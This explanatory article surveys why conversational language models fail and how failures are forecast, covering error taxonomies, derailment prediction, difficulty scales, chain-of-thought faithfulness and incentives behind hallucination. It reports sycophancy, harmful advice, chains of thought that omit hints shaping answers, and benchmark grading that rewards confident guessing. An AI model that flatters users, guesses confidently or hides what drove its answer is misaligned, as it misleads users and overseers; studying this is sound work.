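# Predicting and explaining failures in conversational language models

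## What counts as a failure in a conversation with a language model?

A chat model is a language model trained further to answer users in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most of their replies are usable, but some are false or contradict what the model wrote shortly before, and a few encourage a person to do something dangerous. These failures often follow a run of good replies, and the companies that build the models cannot reliably predict when they will happen. Researchers have several competing explanations for the failures and a growing number of methods for detecting them early, but none of these is complete.

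A turn is one message by the user or one reply by the model. A failure is a reply that, by a standard stated in advance, is false, incoherent, harmful or unfaithful to earlier instructions. The standard must be stated in advance because people who judge the same reply disagree surprisingly often.

### How a chat model writes a reply

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, starts by defining a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", for example, "all" is likely and "wasn't" is not. In practice, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy splits into 27 tokens. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and computes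 new probabilities from the longer text, repeating this until it produces a token that marks the end.

A model's context is all the text it reads at a given step. In a chat model, the context starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer puts before anything the user types. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* quotes from a 1,700-word system prompt that Anthropic wrote for a Claude model, which covers topics ranging from weapons to the length of bullet points. The user's first message, the model's reply and all later messages follow the system prompt in one long string. The model receives instructions from the first turn, and its own earlier mistakes, only as text further back in that string.

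A neural network, usually a transformer, computes the probabilities from the context. It first turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an American engineering college, describe each token position as having a residual stream, a list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. Part of a layer consists of attention heads, which compute how much each earlier token counts for the current one and move information between positions accordingly. The rest of the layer works on one position at a time. In an example from older slides by Rose-Hulman (2024), a text mentions an animal and later "it", and the sixth layer's numbers for "it" draw heavily on the fifth layer's numbers for "animal".

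After the last layer the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before it does so, the program can divide each score u by a number τ, the temperature:

p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

*Large Language Models* works this through for "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words:

| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
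|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Text becomes dull and repetitive when a model always picks the most probable next word. If the model instead samples from all possible words according to their probability, it picks unlikely words often enough to spoil sentences, because there are so many of them. Developers usually choose a setting in between, which leaves some randomness, so the same context can produce a good reply one time and a bad one the next. A single successful test is therefore weak evidence that a prompt works reliably.

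Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in training an assistant. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of web text, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. This formula favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. At this stage the model always receives the real preceding text, whereas in a conversation it has to continue from its own output.

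Instruction tuning continues the same training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of replies to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to favor the chosen one. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the chosen reply declines while the rejected one starts with fake expense reports. The last stage is reinforcement learning on multi-step problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The finished model still predicts the next token, but its probabilities have shifted toward what a helpful assistant would write.

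### Five kinds of failure

The simplest kind of failure is a false statement. For example, a user asks when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, and the model answers 1921 instead of 1911, in the same tone it would use for the right date. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood presented as fact.

A model contradicts itself when two of its statements conflict. For example, it might tell a visitor that a museum is closed on Mondays and, six turns later, schedule a visit there for Monday afternoon. Incoherence is a more severe form of the same problem, as when the model answers a question about opening hours with a remark about the taste of apples.

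Suppose a user asks at the start of a conversation for all measurements in metric units, and on the twelfth turn the model gives an oven temperature in Fahrenheit. The model has failed to follow an earlier instruction, even though the temperature is correct.

A model also fails when it gives in to a mistaken objection. For example, a user asks for 7 times 8 and the model answers 56. The user insists the answer is 54, and the model apologises and agrees. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

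Harmful advice can be the most pleasant of the five to read. For example, a user writes that she hasn't eaten for two days and wants to keep going, and the model praises her willpower and suggests ways to suppress her hunger.

The last reply might not contain a single false sentence. False statements can also be the right response, as when a teacher asks for three wrong answers to put in a quiz. A detector that checks facts would miss the fasting advice, and a filter for dangerous topics would miss the wrong date for Marie Curie. Anyone who claims to predict failures therefore needs to specify which kinds they mean.

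*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) sorts failures in simulated, emotionally difficult conversations into affective misalignment (the reply misjudges the user's feelings), ethical guidance failure, and a mixture of both. None of these main categories covers truth. One example of a failure is a model that goes along with a user's harmful intent. This is not rare when prompts are provocative, at least in older models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53% of the 1,200 replies, according to the summary in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026). The share was 44% for self-harm and 66% for eating disorders, and repeats of the same prompt gave mixed results. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no known study has repeated the test on a 2026 model.

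### Dialogue breakdown before large language models

Researchers were classifying chatbot errors before ChatGPT existed. Much of this work comes from Ryuichiro Higashinaka, a longtime researcher at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, and his collaborators. They started with dialogue breakdown, where the user cannot proceed with the conversation. For a 2015 competition, described in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues had annotators label each chatbot message as not a breakdown (easy to continue), a possible breakdown (difficult to continue smoothly) or a breakdown (difficult to continue). In their example, the chatbot says that it is nice to go shopping alone and, four turns later, that it is fun to go with somebody.

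Thirty people labelled each chatbot utterance in the test set, and their agreement was low. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is unanimity. Merging the two breakdown labels raised it only to 0.27. The organisers concluded that many utterances had no single correct label, and they scored detectors partly on how well they matched the spread of the annotators' labels.

Identifying the type of error was just as hard at first. In *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015) based 16 error types largely on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should give the right amount of information and be truthful, relevant and clear. Agreement between annotators on the types averaged 0.24. They had trouble applying the maxims because a chatbot that produces nonsense is hardly breaking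 a rule of cooperation between speakers. A second scheme, made by clustering over 1,500 written comments on errors, was easier to use but specific to the chatbots of the time.

Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, merged the two. The result has 17 types. They differ in how much of the conversation one must read to see the error, and in whether the utterance breaks the form of conversation or only fails in content:

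| What one must look at | Violation of form | Violation of content |
|---|---|---|
| The utterance alone | Uninterpretable; grammatical error | Semantic error; wrong information |
| The reply to the last message | Ignores a question, request, proposal or greeting | Ignores what the user expected |
| The conversation so far | Unclear intention; unexplained change of topic; missing information | Self-contradiction; contradiction of the user; repetition |
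| Society at large | Offensiveness | Lack of common sense |

On the same dialogues, expert agreement rose from 0.19 with the Grice-based types to 0.57. The team also compared three older chatbots with two newer ones built on neural networks. Self-contradiction made up 12% and 27% of the newer chatbots' errors, but 2% or less of the older ones'. Wrong information was also common in the newer two, and the researchers considered both errors typical of recent systems. The evidence for this is weak in the case of wrong information, because one of the older chatbots had the highest share of the five (57%), and the newer ones contributed ten dialogues each.

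*ChatChecker* (2025) still uses the taxonomy, including it in the instructions for a language model that looks for breakdowns. But the concept of breakdown is too narrow for current chat models. A reply that gives in to a user's wrong answer for 7 times 8, or that encourages a fast, makes the conversation easier to continue, so it would count as no breakdown under the three labels.

### Explaining, forecasting and detecting

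Explaining a failure means identifying its cause. An explanation can be tested by removing the proposed cause, which should make the failures rarer. Forecasting a failure means estimating how likely it is before the model produces the bad reply, while detection means judging text that already exists. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. For example, a developer may know exactly why a model tends to agree with users but be unable to predict which conversations will suffer from it, and a forecaster can make use of a regularity that nobody understands.

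The timing of a warning also matters. Before release, a developer can use tests to estimate how often a model will fail, but not in which conversations. Once the user's message arrives, the context and the numbers inside the network provide evidence before the model starts its reply, and each new token adds more. After the reply, a checker can read the whole text, but it matters a great deal whether the user has read it too. In Higashinaka's competition, detectors saw the conversation only up to the suspect utterance, because the organisers wanted systems that avoid a breakdown rather than recover from one. Some methods update their warning as the conversation goes on. The method in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) recomputes at each turn how many steps remain until a tipping point, the step at which output changes from desirable to undesirable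 content.

Four terms describe how good any such method is. The base rate is the share of all replies that are failures. A false alarm is a warning about a reply that would have been acceptable. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its share of correct answers. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen good reply. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

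AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still give mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Even when failures are common, a detector can achieve high recall, the share of real failures it catches, by flagging too many conversations. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o predicted which conversations would turn hostile. Half of them did, but the model flagged 73.6%. This gave it high recall, but at least 23.6 of every 100 conversations must have been false alarms, which is nearly half of those that stayed civil.

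### Early signs in human conversations

That test comes from research on conversations between people. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) asked whether the first comment and the first reply could predict whether a polite discussion would end in a personal attack. They wanted to find warning signs while someone could still save the conversation, whereas earlier work had mostly looked for abuse after it happened.

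The researchers used about 50 million conversations from the discussion pages where Wikipedia's editors argue over articles. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so they used a toxicity classifier to pick candidate conversations and had crowdworkers check them. They kept a conversation as "awry-turning" only if all three annotators saw a personal attack at the end. They matched each one with a conversation from the same page that stayed civil throughout, so that a heated topic would not reveal which of the two ended in an attack. This left 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs.

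Conversations that later turned hostile more often began with a direct question or a sentence starting with "you". Those that stayed civil more often opened with greetings, thanks or hedges such as "it seems", and the replies more often contained sentences starting with "I" or "we". Eventual victims also used "you" unusually often when replying to their future attackers, as if pushing back.

These cues predicted failure only modestly well. Given only the first exchange of each conversation in a pair, a classifier that used them picked the one that would go wrong 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding toxicity scores raised this to 64.9%, while human volunteers were right 72% of the time. The test is similar to AUROC, but each bad case is paired with a matched good one instead of a random one, which makes the task harder. Accuracy did not fall when the attack came later.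 The cues alone were right in 67.4% of pairs where it came only after the fourth comment.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they had found only correlations. A blunt question may provoke the other editor, or it may be an early sign of hostility that would have appeared anyway. They also read the conversations that both the classifier and the volunteers had misjudged. Some had seemed likely to turn hostile until a level-headed participant calmed things down or somebody apologised, which a forecast from the first exchange cannot take into account. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, have since built a common benchmark for the task, with a measure of how well a forecaster revises its prediction as the conversation unfolds.

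## Why are a model's errors hard to foresee?

Developers can inspect every part of a language model, but its errors are hard to foresee because nobody wrote the rules its weights encode. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama 3.1 405B and read all 405 billion of its weights, and a researcher who runs it can record every number it computes on the way to a reply. When a bank's software refuses a withdrawal, a programmer can find the line of code that compares the amount with the balance, and a specification states what should happen when the amount is larger. A chat model contains no such line for dates, sums or medical advice. Its weights come from training, and no specification lists the inputs on which they produce a bad reply.

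### Too many inputs to test

Developers look for failures by trying inputs, but they can try only a tiny fraction of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^20 messages left, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to get through them. Each further turn in the conversation multiplies the number again. Some failures are too rare to turn up in the sample that testers can try.

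A model's errors are hard to foresee because similar inputs don't reliably lead to similar results, so testing a sample of inputs isn't enough. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, describe how a model can fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then get "3913 + 92 =" right. They tested every question in 15 wordings that a person might naturally use. The results of models without instruction tuning depended heavily on the wording, even for plain addition. Tuned models were more stable, but at some levels of difficulty the wording still made a large difference. The researchers could not recommend one safe wording, because some wordings that worked well on hard questions caused more errors on easy ones. The models date from 2020 to 2023, and no known study has repeated the measurement on 2026 models.

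Random sampling also makes errors harder to foresee, even when the wording of a question stays the same. In 2023, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* reported that models changed their answers when asked the same grammar question again. But chance is the easiest of these difficulties to deal with. A developer can ask a question a hundred times and measure how often the model fails, or set the temperature to 0 so that the model always picks the most probable token. Models can still make errors at temperature 0, however. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of unreliable answers from models too new for their study, including Llama 3.1 405B, which they ran at temperature 0.

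### Easy for people, hard for the model

If a model failed only on questions that people find hard, users could trust it with the easy ones. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this is true of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about nearby cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people they would expect to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" rates 18, and "ngiotuq" rates 50. They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant reply declines the question or isn't an answer.

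How hard people find a question broadly predicted errors, as nearly all models did worse on harder questions. But the models still made errors at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The only exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

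Older models often failed in ways anyone could spot, producing text that didn't answer the question. In the tuned models, plausible wrong answers replaced many of these replies, and GPT-4 almost never avoided answering. The models also didn't reliably decline more often as questions got harder. People asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones. Only easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to verify, came close to being safe.

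These results are now dated. The study left out reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The follow-up document includes two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, but its examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often these models fail.

Later models are much better on average, but the tasks they fail still don't match the tasks people find hard. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known puzzles so that the solution became trivial. A river-crossing riddle would become trivial, for example, if the boat could hold everyone at once. Reasoning models still failed on such puzzles, even when they could solve differently described problems that required the same logic. The opposite mismatch is also common. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that many exam questions that are hard for students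 are trivial for models. It defines a "savant rate", the share of the hardest third of questions that over 90% of models solve, and a "brittleness rate", the share of the easiest third on which the pass rate is below 50%.

Longer reasoning can make a model's errors harder to predict from how difficult people find the questions. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares models' failures with official error rates from South Korea's college entrance exam, and finds that extra computation changes which questions a model solves as well as how many. The human rates are approximate here because the researchers turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains of thought on competition problems that people find harder. But at high reasoning effort, longer chains were associated with more failures, and human difficulty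 became a worse guide to what the model could solve.

A programmer who judged a reasoning model by their own difficulties would often be wrong about where it fails. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on code deliberately made hard to read, and concluded that reasoning models struggle on the same tasks as people, while other models don't. But the correlations were only about 0.24 to 0.30, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

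### Rating what a question demands

A more careful description of each question might predict a model's errors better than a general impression of how hard the question is. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wanted a prediction for each question, which scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, don't provide. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but this average doesn't show which questions it will get wrong.

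In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more, for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, a puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

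The next step is to measure a model's ability on each scale. For natural science, say, the researchers took at each level only those questions whose other demands were no higher, and worked out what share of them the model answered correctly. They then fitted a logistic curve to these shares, which falls as the demand d rises:

p(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(s · (d − a)))

Here p is the probability of success, s sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. A model's profile consists of eighteen such abilities.

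Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands roughly predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and gives a reason. In the preprint's toy example, a model with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. The comparison also helps explain real scores. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. It got 90.5% right on school mathematics problems that typically demand 2 or less on those scales, but only 13.3% on olympiad problems, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

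For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models. Each program averages many decision trees to estimate the probability of success from the 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The average AUROC was 0.84 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks not seen in training, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. Across these settings, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates grew from 1 to 4 percentage points. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

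An AUROC of 0.75 is high enough to help choose between models for a job, but too low to establish that a single reply is correct. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell mainly for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, and nobody appears to have published the same test for 2026 models. Testing those models would require harder questions, since the current set has very few at level 5 or above. It would also require conversations, because these benchmarks consist mostly of isolated questions.

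### Grouping questions by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mostly by which models failed them and very little by what the tasks are about. Saban collected the results of 18 models on tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. Each task has a row showing whether each model passed or failed, with estimates for missing results. An algorithm then groups tasks with similar rows. Most of the 25 groups mix benchmarks, so general-knowledge questions can end up beside programming exercises.

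To test the groups, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the remaining models, and predicted the missing model's weak groups from the record of the most similar model. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. The 0.88 is not comparable with the 0.75 above, because it is for predicting whether a model will fail at least half of a group of tasks, rather than one particular task. The groups also reduce the number of tasks needed for testing. Fifty tasks spread across them ranked a new model's weaknesses about as accurately as 500 random tasks did.

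The data may be unreliable, though. By the paper's own counts, all four recent models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 356 of the 500 from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Yet GPT-4o, an older model, got 87.6% right on a harder version of MMLU in the tests by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. A scoring fault is more likely than real failure on so many tasks, and would mean that the method has partly learned to predict the fault.

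*FailureScope* also covers 363 multi-turn tasks, which Saban grouped by the results of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five models failed the tasks in the largest group, which has 162 tasks, mostly the longest conversations. But Saban selected this set for difficulty, so it can't show how often long conversations fail in ordinary use.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

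If a chain of thought showed how a model arrived at its answer, a reader could catch an error as it develops. Researchers test this by adding something to the prompt that could change the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the question again with an opening line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is the likely cause, and a faithful account should mention it.

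A model's errors are hard to foresee partly because its chain of thought often omits what influenced its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) summarises earlier experiments showing that a hint can shift a model's answers even if its chain of thought never mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes similar omissions without a planted hint. Models had a systematic bias in their answers to ordinary questions and wrote justifications that left it out. Reasoning models did this less than others, but they still did it.

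*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes that a chain of thought is unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint, though its experiments used only small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The objection is reasonable, since a few paragraphs can't list everything that influenced billions of calculations. *Thought Branches* therefore restarts the model many times from different points in its chain of thought and measures where the hinted answer becomes more likely, rather than only checking whether the hint is mentioned. This can distinguish a single bad step from a slight bias that builds up along the way.

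A model's chain of thought can also reveal influences that its final answer leaves out. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 97.8% and 5.3%, respectively. A user who sees only the answer would miss a warning that a program reading the chain of thought could catch. These percentages are rough because they come from keyword matching. Faithfulness is also hard to score, since two automatic methods in the same study rated 69.7% and 82.6% of cases faithful. Chains of thought were less faithful about hints that apply social pressure than about hints that involve breaking a rule, which makes sycophancy harder to catch by reading them.

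Asking a model in advance which questions it will get wrong doesn't help much. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, most models were poor at predicting their own errors.

### What the internal numbers can explain

Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers instead of its words. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses probes, small classifiers that take these numbers before the reply begins and estimate whether it will be correct. The estimates are better than guessing, so the numbers already contain some information about whether the model will fail. When the model reasons for longer, simple probes lose much of their accuracy but more flexible ones recover most of it, which suggests that the information is still there in a more complicated form.

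A probe doesn't explain the failure, because it can use anything that tends to accompany failures, such as an unfamiliar topic, whether or not it causes them. Even an experiment that removed a real cause from the computation would explain only one type of error. No known method can determine from a chat model's weights all the inputs on which the model will fail.

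## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Researchers can partly explain confident falsehoods without looking at a model's weights. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain. No chatbot declined to answer or asked for more context.

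The article is a revised version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining produces models that guess, and that the usual way of grading them then rewards guessing.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Chatbots repeat some falsehoods from the web, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. The proof compares generating valid text with classifying text as valid or invalid. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify it, by accepting texts it gives a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. A model that misclassifies many texts this way must also generate many errors.

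To state this exactly, divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. A base model, which has had only pretraining, writes an error with probability err. Now set the judge a test. Half of the test items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the source of the training text, and half are errors picked evenly from E. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of items it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then

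err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model writes texts that the judge accepts and how often the training source produces them.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge's other mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Valid texts make up half of the test, so twice the share of these mistakes equals the share of the training source that the judge rejects. The model's total probability of producing rejected texts matches that share to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors, and adding the contributions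 from accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

One person's birthday is a simple example. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half of the test. Therefore err_iiv is 1/2 and δ is 0, so the model must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

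A model could avoid every error by always writing "I don't know", but then δ would be large, because ordinary text rarely consists of that sentence. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if a model writes the accepted texts too rarely or too often, scaling their probabilities up or down would reduce its training penalty. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, but of the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states. Later training can make δ large again, so the theorem constrains base models but not necessarily the chat models people use.

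### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in her notes. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

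The same reasoning applies to training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A base model imitates text that usually gives a date, so it gives a date too, and it should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The birthdays that appeared once only help estimate how many are missing altogether. The model may have memorised them, so the errors need not fall on them.

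The exact theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate sr is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With a million examples, it drops to about 8% minus δ, so the rule of thumb holds only with a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between singletons and hallucinations.

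The rare-fact theorem fits some familiar errors better than others. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, which appear many times in training text. But models are notorious for inventing references, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model rather than missing data, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give the same explanation for spelling puzzles. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though there is only one. It reads the word as four tokens rather than eight letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got it right.

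The general bound covers all these causes but doesn't identify which one will affect a given question, so it explains falsehoods better than it predicts them.

Another objection concerns the meaning of "error". *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, treated only what was in the training documents as true. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The objection is weaker against the newer version, in which E can be any set of errors, including plausible falsehoods.

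### Grading that rewards guessing

Training after pretraining removes many of these guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that others survive because developers grade models the way schools grade exams. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as grader, and its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a reply with factual errors.

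Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, and sometimes as the reward in reinforcement learning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without the correct number scores zero. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so preference alignment can have the same effect.

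The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes, a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average. On an open question, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

But the fact that guessing is rewarded doesn't prove that the reward causes the falsehoods people see. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them in an experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows roughly equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

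*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that incentives matter. In its experiments, models received some credit for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments can't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from benchmarks.

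### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs 3. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is above 0.75. At 80% confidence an answer gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. In general, a penalty of L makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

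Exams have long used such penalties. The new part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty for an error, and to do so in the benchmarks that developers already care about instead of in separate hallucination tests.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and says "I don't know" if its answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, which for Grok 4 fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models, and Grok 4's rose from 0.22 to 0.26. It also appeared to help with a stated penalty of 0, but in that case the researchers used a different method that picked the better of two answers, so the result is not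 evidence about abstention.

A model that is told the rule may not follow it. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Developers would probably have to train models under such rules, which the experiment did not test. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

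Some critics doubt that people want a more cautious chatbot. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter on OpenAI's results who calculated that a model with so few errors would answer "I don't know" more than half the time, and who argued that nobody would use it. The figure comes from a test full of obscure questions, such as the years in which a Mexican general was vice president, so it probably exaggerates how often the model would decline in everyday use. The commercial worry is still reasonable, because a developer whose chatbot declines more often could lose users to a chatbot that guesses.

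### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) instead concludes that no training or grading can eliminate hallucination. The paper assumes a function f that gives the one correct output for every input. Under its definition, a model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

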